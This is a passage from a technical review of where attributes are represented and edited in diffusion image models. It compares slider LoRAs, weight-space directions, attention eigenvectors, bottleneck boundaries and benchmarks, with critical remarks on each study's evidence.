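### Finding many sliders from one prompt

A user has to think of an attribute before training a Concept Slider for it. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, find the attributes automatically from the variety among images that share a prompt:

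1. Generate about 5,000 images from a prompt such as "picture of a monster", each from a different initial noise, and keep the predicted clean image at each step.
2. Convert these predictions to CLIP embeddings and find their principal components, v_1, v_2 and so on.
3. Train one LoRA per component, so that attaching it moves the image's CLIP embedding in that component's direction.

The training loss for slider i is 1 − cos(Δφ_i, v_i), where Δφ_i is the change in the CLIP embedding. A vision-language model then labels each slider using images from before and after the edit. Most experiments used a distilled, four-step version of Stable Diffusion XL, for which training 64 sliders took under two hours on one GPU. Rank 1 worked better than higher ranks for the same amount of training.

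The sliders' targets are principal components, which are always orthogonal. This should keep the sliders distinct, though a slider may miss its target. The comparison with other objectives is more informative. When the researchers trained several sliders on one concept without separate targets, many were redundant or useless. When they computed the principal components from the images themselves instead of their CLIP embeddings, the sliders mostly changed color, shape and texture.

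With three random sliders switched on for each image, people judged sets of images more diverse than sets from the unmodified model in 72.4% of comparisons, while the match with the prompt stayed about the same. Since almost any disturbance of the weights would add variety, a comparison with random low-rank changes would have been useful.

Tests against a reference collection address this problem better, because useless variety would make the match worse. On captions of everyday photographs, a general set of 64 sliders lowered the Fréchet inception distance of the distilled model from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the 11.72 of full Stable Diffusion XL. For art, the reference was a set of images in the styles of 4,388 artists that users had found by hand. Ten automatic sliders covered these styles just as well as 64 Concept Sliders with prompts from a language model, and adding more automatic sliders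 improved coverage up to about 40.

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues describe the sliders as a decomposition of the model's visual knowledge. In the concept and art experiments, however, the images analyzed came from full Stable Diffusion XL, while the sliders modified its distilled version. The directions therefore describe how the larger model's images vary, as measured by CLIP, and training makes the smaller model's images vary in the same ways. Replacing CLIP with a face-recognition network produced sliders for "person" that also had recognizable effects on police officers, athletes and dogs.

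### A space made of 65,000 models

LoRAs can also serve as data. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 65,000 times, each time on a different face, and looked for directions among the resulting weights. They call the method weights2weights:

1. Take a labeled celebrity photograph and generate ten pictures of the same person with another model.
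2. Fine-tune a rank-1 LoRA on these pictures until the prompt "[v] person", with a made-up word in place of [v], produces that person.
3. List all the numbers in the LoRA as one long vector θ, so that each person becomes a point.
4. Find the first 1,000 principal components of all the points.
5. Fit a linear classifier to the photographs' labels, such as "beard" or "narrow eyes". The direction n at right angles to its boundary is the direction for that attribute.

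Editing a person then means computing θ + α · n. This gives a new model in which "[v] person" has a beard in every picture, whatever the noise or the rest of the prompt. In the example images, other people in the scene hardly change.

Each vector has 99,648 numbers. Dravid and colleagues write that they changed only the query and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, but rank-1 changes to those matrices would take only 49,728 numbers. Including the query and value matrices of the self-attention layers brings the total to exactly 99,648, so the fine-tuning probably changed both kinds of layer.

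They tested the edits on people left out of the analysis and compared the results with those from Concept Sliders and from adding the attribute to the prompt. They measured identity similarity with a face-recognition network.

| Edit | Identity, prompt | Identity, Concept Slider | Identity, weights2weights | CLIP gain, prompt | CLIP gain, Concept Slider | CLIP gain, weights2weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
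| Gender | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1.98 | 3.50 | 4.13 |
| Chubby | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The row for "chubby" is the fairest comparison between weights2weights and Concept Sliders because the two edits had almost the same CLIP gain. In that row, weights2weights preserved identity better. In a 25-person study, participants preferred weights2weights edits to those of Concept Sliders 71.6% of the time. But weights2weights used tens of thousands of labeled faces, while the sliders were trained on a few phrases, and it can edit only models already fine-tuned to generate one particular person.

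Restricting fine-tuning to this space also helps when only one photograph of a person is available. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single photograph gave an identity score of 0.43. Adjusting only the coordinates along 10,000 principal components gave 0.64 and took about a quarter of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on several photographs gave 0.69.

Attributes that often occur together, such as gender and facial hair, stay entangled. The leading principal components mix age, hair color and hairstyle, so the method needs labels. The directions for pairs such as "young" and "bald" overlapped less when the collection had more models. Smaller collections of models for 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car also had directions that changed size or body type, though the evidence for these directions is example pictures.

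The straight directions are not very surprising, because all the models start from the same weights and change only a little. For small changes, the total weight change is roughly the sum of the contributions from each feature of the training pictures, so models trained on bearded men would share a component of the change. This requires the base model to respond to beards in a similar way on different faces, so the straight directions are also evidence that it does.

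### Directions computed from the original weights

Both kinds of LoRA come from training, so neither describes the original weights directly. Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, calculate directions from weights that nobody has modified. A self-attention layer multiplies each feature vector by the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to get its query, key and value. Adding a vector n of length 1 to the features changes these three products by a total squared length of nᵀCn, where

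C = W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V

The eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that change the products most. The method computes these directions from the weights and adds one of them to the activations between 80% and 50% of the noise scale, leaving the weights unchanged.

Anand and colleagues get from these products to the attention layer's output by assuming that the features at these steps are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They also need each position to attend almost entirely to itself, which doesn't follow from that assumption. The formula is best understood as a guess at which directions matter, to be judged by the resulting images.

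In a face model, leading eigenvectors changed age and gender, and later ones changed smaller regions of the face. Across 15 directions and 100 images, identity similarity was 0.82, versus 0.75 for Asyrp, and a CLIP measure of the edit was 0.75, versus 0.62. That CLIP measure normally captures the direction of a change but not its size, so milder edits could score well on both measures. Finding and applying an edit took 3 seconds, versus 475 for Asyrp.

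These results suggest that the weights make the network especially sensitive to some meaningful directions. But a large eigenvalue only means that a layer responds strongly to a direction. People still have to look at the images to find out what that direction changes, such as a smile.

### Programs that write weight edits

In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models write a separate program for each edit. A typical task is to make every prompt for "a cat" produce a green cat while leaving other animals unchanged. Each program generates candidate changes to the 32 key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4's cross-attention layers. A numerical search then uses CLIP scores to set how much of each change to apply.

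Twenty-four edits were tested on prompts for new scenes. An image passed the CLIP test if its CLIP score was closer to the new description than to the old one. A stricter test, using a vision-language model, required the subject to be present and the whole image to match the new description.

| Method | Success, stricter test | Success, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, an earlier editor with a fixed formula | 28.0% | 55.1% |
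| Extended version of TIME, written by hand | 27.7% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, first program | 30.4% | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, after rewriting | 30.8% | 80.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, first program | 37.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, after rewriting | 28.0% | 86.8% |
| Original model, given the new description | 40.4% | 79.6% |

The comparison planned in advance, between the rewritten Opus programs and the hand-written editor, showed no advantage for the programs. The 10-point gain for Astra's first programs is one of 288 comparisons and is not significant under the strictest correction for that number, so the result needs repeating. All 24 of these programs protected certain text encodings exactly. If h is a protected encoding, such as that of the empty prompt, every proposed change D satisfies D · h = 0, so the layer's response to h stays the same whatever strengths are chosen. It is unclear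 whether this protection caused the gain. Adding a version of it to the hand-written editor made no detectable difference on the new scenes, and lowered success on the stricter test by 7.2 points on the benchmark's own varied prompts.

After Astra rewrote its programs using the CLIP scores and test pictures, its CLIP result improved but its score on the stricter measure fell by 9.7 points. One image counted as a success under CLIP although the cat had disappeared. An edit can raise a picture's CLIP score while removing its subject, so the CLIP gains of Concept Sliders also warrant caution.

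### A direction the model had to learn

The original model sometimes cannot produce the change that a slider should make. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a slider for switching on lamps in photographs of rooms. The base model often adds a bright lamp without the matching shadows and reflections, so its own predictions would be a poor training target. The slider was instead trained on about 320 pairs of images, mostly synthetic, each showing a lamp on and off.

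To isolate what the LoRA adds, they run the model on the same input with the adapter at +s and at −s:

Δ = [v(+s) − v(−s)] / 2s

Here v is what FLUX predicts instead of noise. Anything common to both runs, including the base model's own behavior, cancels out. An extra term in the training loss links this direction for switching a lamp on to the direction for switching it off.

Even so, they trained a separate adapter to turn lamps off instead of using a negative scale, because removing the light means restoring colors and details that glare has hidden. The first adapter scored higher than four other systems on a combined measure, with 0.608 against 0.591 for the closest, but the researchers chose how to weight the measure's components themselves and tested on a small set of published examples. The adapter did poorly on types of lamp missing from its training data, such as long fluorescent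 tubes.

### Was the attribute already in those weights?

A Concept Slider trained from words learns to reproduce changes that the original model can already make. Composition, which used the same model with unchanged weights, achieved 80% of the slider's CLIP gain for age and nearly all of it for the sky. Likewise, the weight-writing programs' best result for "a cat" and similar prompts came close to, but didn't exceed, the original model's result when the prompt described the new version. These edits connect a prompt to a response that the model could already produce. They show that a small weight change is enough to make the connection, but not that the edited matrices stored the attribute.

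The choice of layers supports this. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues put their sliders in cross-attention, while He and colleagues left cross-attention out of theirs. Chiu, Fang and Chen, in *Text Slider*, trained low-rank directions in the text encoder and left the image model unchanged. If an attribute can be controlled from all these places, a working slider in one of them doesn't show where the knowledge is stored. That place may be one of many where a small change produces the same result.

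A weight change's low rank does not imply that the base model already had the concept or skill it adds. Dravid and colleagues taught a model a new person with a rank-1 LoRA, which had about 0.01% as many parameters as the U-Net. Golenderov and colleagues used a LoRA to add a skill that the base model lacked.

It still seems likely that the weights organize attributes in a fairly simple way. Six pairs of faces contain far too little information to teach a network what eyes look like at every angle and in every style, so a slider trained on them that works on new faces must be using knowledge the model already had. The same is true of a slider for hands, which Gandikota and colleagues trained with phrases such as "realistic hands, five fingers" and "poorly drawn hands". Raters found distorted hands in 62% of ordinary Stable Diffusion XL images and in 22% of images with the slider. The slider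 was trained without pictures of good hands, so the model must already have been able to draw better hands than it usually did. In addition, thousands of separately fine-tuned models share straight directions for attributes, and eigenvectors of untouched weights change a face's age.

This is convincing evidence that the model as a whole stores knowledge of eyes, hands and age. It doesn't show that the knowledge is in the matrices a slider modifies, because those matrices could be activating knowledge stored in other layers. None of these studies damaged the original weights along a slider's direction to test whether, for example, the model could still draw old people.

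## The four places compared

A user can make a face smile by editing the prompt embedding, the activations or the weights, and the three pictures may look identical. This doesn't reveal where the model represents the smile, and a layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show why.

### Three edits with the same result

Let the prompt embedding be e = (1, 1), and let the layer multiply it by the weight matrix

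W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]]

The activation is then W · e = (2, 1). Suppose the first of these numbers is the amount of smile. Each of three edits raises it from 2 to 3:

| Edit | Activation for prompt (1, 1) | Activation for prompt (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Add (0.5, 0) to the prompt embedding | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Add (1, 0) to the activation | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Add [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]] to the weights | (3, 1) | (2, −1) |

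With the prompt (1, 1), the edits give the same result. The weight edit adds half of each input to the smile, so it adds 1 for (1, 1), 2 for (2, 2), and nothing for (1, −1), where the two halves cancel.

One prompt also can't determine the weight edit. Any top row whose two numbers sum to 1 has the same effect on (1, 1), including (1, 0) and (3, −2), but for (1, −1) the first adds 1 to the smile and the second adds 5. Similarly, a handful of prompts can't determine the weights of a LoRA trained on them.

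Because this layer is linear, the prompt edit and the activation edit have the same effect on every prompt, and they differ only if the weights change. If fine-tuning changed the 2 in W to a 3, the prompt edit would add 1.5 and the activation edit would still add 1. Real networks are nonlinear, so two edits that match on one prompt usually differ on others, even with the same weights.

Seeds matter for a similar reason. Suppose the initial noise adds a random Gaussian number to the smile, and the face visibly smiles when the total exceeds 2.5. All three edits then change the expression only when that number lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which happens for 38% of seeds. The other faces either smile already or stay neutral. An edit that works on one seed may do nothing on another, so a fair comparison needs many prompts and many seeds.

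### Reading knowledge of objects

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) trained the same kind of probe at three places in one model. It used a dataset in which people had rated 1,000 nouns on 229 attributes from 1 to 5. A bear, for example, might get a 5 for "is it dangerous?" and a 1 for "is it lightweight?". The study used each noun as a one-word prompt to generate 50 images with Stable Diffusion, and saved the output of every layer of the CLIP text encoder. It also saved the bottleneck features and the U-Net's output at each of the 50 denoising steps. Linear probes then predicted the ratings of nouns left out of training.

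Nearly all the probes did better than chance, including 99.74% of those on the final compressed image. The average error was lowest at the last layer of CLIP. The bottleneck had a lower error than the U-Net's output at every step. The bottleneck's error hardly changed from step to step, while the output's error rose over the early steps and then leveled off.

Braunstein and colleagues also measured whether pairs of attributes were entangled, meaning that a probe's weights for them were more similar, or more opposite, than expected by chance. They applied the same test to the human ratings and counted the pairs for which the probe and the ratings gave different results.

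| Place | Entangled only in the probes | Entangled only in human ratings | Same in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
| Bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| U-Net output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

They conclude that attributes become more entangled as the model turns text into an image. However, the strictness of the test varies across the three places. The probes used about 120 principal components for CLIP, but between 1,550 and 1,950 for the U-Net's output. Two random vectors of 120 numbers often have a cosine similarity of 0.1 by chance, while two vectors of 1,700 numbers almost never do. A pair of attributes with that similarity would count as unrelated in CLIP but as entangled in the output. This difference could produce a good part of the trend. The last column also fits poorly with the work's title, because the output matches human judgments more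 often than CLIP does.

### Does the image model only decode?

Braunstein and colleagues conclude from the lower error at CLIP that the text encoder supplies the semantic understanding and the diffusion process is only a visual decoder, but the experiment can't support a conclusion this strong.

One problem is that all 50 pictures of a bear have the same ratings. The U-Net's information about which noun the user typed must have come from the prompt embedding, so its activations can't contain more of that information than the embedding does, but they can make it easier or harder for a linear probe to use. It is probably harder to use in the U-Net's output, because a bear may stand on the left in one picture and on the right in the next, and a linear probe has separate weights for each position. The results for size fit this explanation. Questions such as "is it bigger than a car?" were easier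 than average at the bottleneck and harder than average at the output, and Braunstein and colleagues suggest that a linear probe can't detect size at the output because no single position expresses it.

Many of the questions also have little to do with generating images. For example, a model can generate an excellent image of a bear without computing whether people love or fear bears.

One-word prompts test how the model represents kinds of object, but most attributes that users want to edit differ between pictures of the same kind. A prompt's embedding is the same for every seed, so it can't account for those differences.

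Models without text are the clearest counterexample. In face models with no text encoder, shifting the bottleneck features along their principal components changes smiles and age, and Chen and colleagues could predict smiles from the initial noise of such a model slightly better than chance. Braunstein and colleagues suggest studying models without text next, but say that the dataset they would need, with ratings of individual images, doesn't exist yet.

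How much the text encoder contributes also depends on the image model. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) removed the context from the prompt embedding by replacing each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences that have the same word in the same position. In "a white box on a black box", the averaged vector for "white" still indicates the color and the word's position in the prompt, but not which box is white, so the image model has to determine that.

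The tests covered three diffusion transformers, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.2 klein. A vision-language model compared pictures made from averaged embeddings with pictures made from full ones. For most models and sets of prompts, it rated the averaged version at least as good in 65% or more of the comparisons. It rated the full version at least as good in 70% to 90%, so context still helps a little. Context helps much more when the picture has to contain written words, where the averaged version was rated at least as good in only 24% to 37% of comparisons.

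U-Nets failed almost completely on the same test. The averaged version was at least as good in 4% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. These low figures suggest that the unfamiliar vectors disrupted the models in general, which would make the test a poor measure of how much context they need. But Spingarn and colleagues also compared a transformer and a U-Net with the same text encoder on a small artificial task, and the gap remained, with 67.56% for the transformer and 26.27% for the U-Net.

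So describing the image model as a decoder fits the Stable Diffusion of 2022 better than it fits FLUX, where the image model itself seems to compute most of the relations between words. A milder version of the idea has some independent support. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (Premkumar, 2025) found that in models that work directly on pixels, a large share of the information in the network serves to reconstruct fine visual detail, while the link between images and their class labels depends on semantic content. Much of what the weights store may therefore be knowledge of how to render things, though this doesn't rule out that they store other information too.

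### Smiles in the noisy state and the bottleneck

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Guided Learning-Free Semantic Control with Diffusion Models*, compared two places in models that take no text. Their method, BoundaryDiffusion, makes one edit in the middle of denoising:

1. Invert about 100 labeled photographs with DDIM, stopping around step 500 of 1,000.
2. Fit a linear classifier to the noisy states x_t and another to the bottleneck features h_t. Each classifier's boundary separates, for example, smiling faces from neutral ones.
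3. Invert the photograph to be edited to the same step, and move its x_t and h_t at right angles to the two boundaries by a chosen distance.
4. Finish denoising with a stochastic sampler.

Fitting a boundary takes about a second. The table shows how often each classifier was right about new images.

| Place | Smile | Glasses | Age | Mustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy state | 86% | 95% | 87% | 96% |
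| Bottleneck features | 98% | 95% | 93% | 96% |

The equal scores for glasses and mustaches may mean little. Only about one celebrity photograph in twenty shows a mustache, so unless the test images were balanced, a classifier that always predicted "no mustache" would be right about 95% of the time. Smiles are far more common, and they are clearly easier to detect from the bottleneck features h_t than from x_t. The network computes h_t from x_t, so the gain must come from its processing, which puts the smile into a form that a linear classifier can use.

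Zhu and colleagues interpret the 86% result as correcting the belief that noisy states lack semantic structure. This is fair for step 500, but the state at that step is partly an image. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, it contains about 28% of the image's amplitude, so a classifier could be detecting a faint mouth.

The proposed explanation for the agreement between the two places relies on a theorem that projecting points onto a random subspace approximately preserves the distances between them. The theorem doesn't apply, because h_t is a learned nonlinear function of x_t, not a random projection.

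In Zhu and colleagues' editing test, moving only the noisy state x_t changed the smile more than moving only the bottleneck features h_t, and moving both had the strongest effect. A change to x_t stays in the state for all the remaining steps, whereas a change to h_t at one step alters a single noise estimate, of which the sampler uses only a small part. The result therefore doesn't mean that the noisy state matters more. Asyrp gets a clear smile from the bottleneck because it repeats its shift over many steps, and Zhu and colleagues note that the bottleneck may need repeated edits.

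The edits were also large, moving the noisy state up to 150 in either direction along one line, or about a third of its length of about 430. Ordinary generation probably never produces states like those from the strongest edits. At large distances the faces became distorted.

At moderate strength, the method did well against two others that need about half an hour of training per attribute. Twenty people saw three versions of each photograph, edited to add or remove a smile, and chose the best.

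| Method | What it changes | Best image quality | Best change of attribute | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionCLIP | All the weights | 3.2% | 8.2% | 86.23 |
| Asyrp | Bottleneck features | 41.3% | 44.9% | 68.38 |
| BoundaryDiffusion | Noisy state and bottleneck features | 55.5% | 46.9% | 63.14 |

This is one of the few comparisons between edits to weights and edits to activations on the same model and attribute, but it covers only three particular methods. Low-rank sliders generally preserve a picture much better than fine-tuning the whole network, as DiffusionCLIP does. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to draw something new, an advantage the smile test doesn't measure. Zhu and colleagues found it hard to turn a dog into a fox with a model that had never learned to draw foxes.

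They chose the middle of denoising partly because edits to inverted initial noise worked poorly. For a model of 64 × 64 faces, freshly drawn noise had an average length of 110.84, compared with 95.06 for inverted noise. Small changes to the inverted noise often distorted the faces with a deterministic sampler, while freshly drawn noise gave smooth transitions. These distortions are another problem caused by the inversion errors that Staniszewski and colleagues measured.

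### Density, smoothness, organization and relevance

Schaerf compares places in a diffusion model by how closely each resembles the latent space of a GAN, using four properties. A space is dense if every likely point gives a plausible image, and smooth if nearby points give similar images. It is organized if distances match the similarities people see and points in between give mixtures, and relevant if changing the point noticeably changes the image.

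| Place | Density | Smoothness | Organization | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial noise | Yes | Partial | No | Partial, composition only |
| Prompt embedding | Mostly | Mostly | No | Strong |
| Finished compressed image | No | No | No | "Purely arbitrary" |

Schaerf's discussion gives no such ratings for the bottleneck. Schaerf points out that the bottleneck is a different space at every step and has a separate vector for each position. The comparison does not include the weights.

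The ratings rest on example images from text-to-image models, and two of them are too strict for other cases. In a face model without text, the noise determines the whole face, not just its composition. The noise is also poorly organized rather than unorganized, since a linear method could identify most handwritten digits from their noise. Schaerf cites an interpolation between a dog and an astronomer riding a horse, which produced the interior of a room, as evidence that the prompt embedding is not organized. But Skierś and colleagues interpolated from "Person" to "Old person" and got faces that aged smoothly. The embedding may be well organized around a single attribute but badly organized between unrelated scenes.

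The rating for the compressed image is odd. The decoder computes the finished picture from that array alone, so no other place could be more relevant in Schaerf's sense.

Schaerf also rates the end token of the prompt as irrelevant to the picture, whereas *STEDiff* (2026) reports that end tokens accumulate much semantic information that helps generation. The two results may concern different things, since a single end token can be dispensable even if the whole set is not. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the padding consists of copies of the end token, and Yu and colleagues generated a dog from the padding alone.

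### A benchmark for sliders

Ezra and colleagues made the most direct comparison of prompt edits with weight edits, testing five kinds of slider on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each of ten concepts, they generated 100 series of images, with seven slider strengths in each series. Their own method, FreeSliders, leaves the prompt embedding and the weights unchanged. After the first steps, which use only the plain prompt, it runs the model three times per step and combines the noise estimates using the formula that Concept Sliders use as a training target.

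The comparison uses three measures. Range is how much the CLIP scores for the two opposite descriptions change between the weakest and strongest settings. Visual change is the average perceptual distance from the unedited picture. Unevenness is the spread in the size of the steps between neighboring settings, so a low value means a smooth slider.

| Method | Where it acts | Range | Visual change | Unevenness | Overall score |
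|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sliders | A token added to the prompt | 0.08 | 0.065 | 0.292 | 0.78 |
| Embedding difference | Prompt embedding | 0.93 | 0.019 | 0.285 | 1.62 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | Prompt and cross-attention maps | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.257 | 1.24 |
| Concept Sliders | Weights | 2.54 | 0.062 | 0.276 | 3.11 |
| FreeSliders | Noise estimate | 2.85 | 0.018 | 0.283 | 3.56 |

The overall score is range / (1 + visual change) + (1 − unevenness). Range mostly determines it, because even the largest visual change in the table, 0.125, lowers the first term by only 11%, and unevenness hardly differs between methods. The separate columns are more useful to someone who cares mostly about keeping the picture intact. The simple embedding difference did this as well as FreeSliders and better than Concept Sliders, though its edits were also weaker.

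The near-zero range of Prompt Sliders in this benchmark conflicts with the results of Sridhar and Vasconcelos, whose tokens beat a LoRA slider on CLIP score. The difference may arise because Sridhar and Vasconcelos trained their tokens only at strengths from 0 to 3, while this benchmark also tests every slider at negative strengths.

The choice of strengths mattered more than the choice between the two best methods. Spacing the strengths by their visible effect raised Concept Sliders' score from 2.26 to 3.11 and FreeSliders' from 3.04 to 3.56, so Concept Sliders with well-chosen strengths scored slightly higher than FreeSliders with the default ones. A study that compares places at a single fixed strength could therefore rank them incorrectly.

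The order also changes with the model. On the video model CogVideoX-2B, the prompt embedding difference scored 2.40, ahead of 2.29 for Concept Sliders, which change the weights. On a sound model, changing the weights scored higher again, at 2.20 against 1.78.

FreeSliders needs no training but takes 9.5 seconds per image, compared with 6.5 for a Concept Slider that took 22 minutes to train. Including training, the Concept Slider takes less total time for more than about 440 images.

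### Reach, cost and failure

The four places differ most in the scope of an edit. Changing the initial noise affects one image, and usually changes far more of it than the user wanted. An edit to the prompt embedding applies to every seed, and an edit to one token mainly affects one subject. A bottleneck direction can work on thousands of images if they are as similar as aligned portraits. A weight edit affects every image the model generates while the edit is on, though the size of the effect depends on the prompt, as in the two-input layer.

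The methods differ in generation time as well as training time. A LoRA can be merged into the weights, after which it adds no time per image, while Asyrp runs the U-Net twice at every edited step. Haas and colleagues point out that dropping the asymmetry avoids the second run.

Typical failures also differ. Some initial noises match a prompt well under weak guidance, while others drift away from it even under strong guidance, as Wang and colleagues note in their work on anchoring. Changes to a noisy state can grow as denoising continues and leave artifacts, according to *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023). At the bottleneck, the main risk is that a method does nothing outside the models it was developed on. Jeong and colleagues moved facial features between portraits by swapping bottleneck features, but plain swaps in Stable Diffusion had almost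 no effect.

The table puts these differences next to the evidence for each sense of "represented".

| | Initial noise | Prompt embedding | Bottleneck features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controls well** | Layout, color, texture | Attributes that words can name | Expression, age and face shape in portraits | Named attributes, new subjects, removal of concepts |
| **Reach of an edit** | One image | One prompt or one subject in it, with any seed | One image, or many similar ones with a shared direction | The whole model, while the edit is on |
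| **Cost** | 0.002 seconds to search a prepared library, about 24 seconds to optimize | None for a difference between prompts, half an hour to train a token | One second to fit a boundary, 20 minutes to train a shift | Under a second for a formula, about 20 minutes for a slider |
| **Usual failure** | Other attributes change too | Linked attributes change, or the change is abrupt | Little effect in some text-to-image models | Side effects at high strength or on prompts nobody tested |
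| **Readable?** | Weakly for smiles, better for clear cases | Yes, for what the prompt specifies | Yes | Labeled directions among fine-tuned models, little evidence for a single model |
| **Controllable?** | Crudely | Yes | Yes in face models | Yes |
| **Causally used?** | Yes with a deterministic sampler | Yes | Yes in face models, barely in Stable Diffusion | Yes for the weights as a whole, rarely tested for one attribute |
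| **Stored?** | No | No, though the text encoder's weights store some of the knowledge | No | Yes in the model as a whole, exact location unknown |
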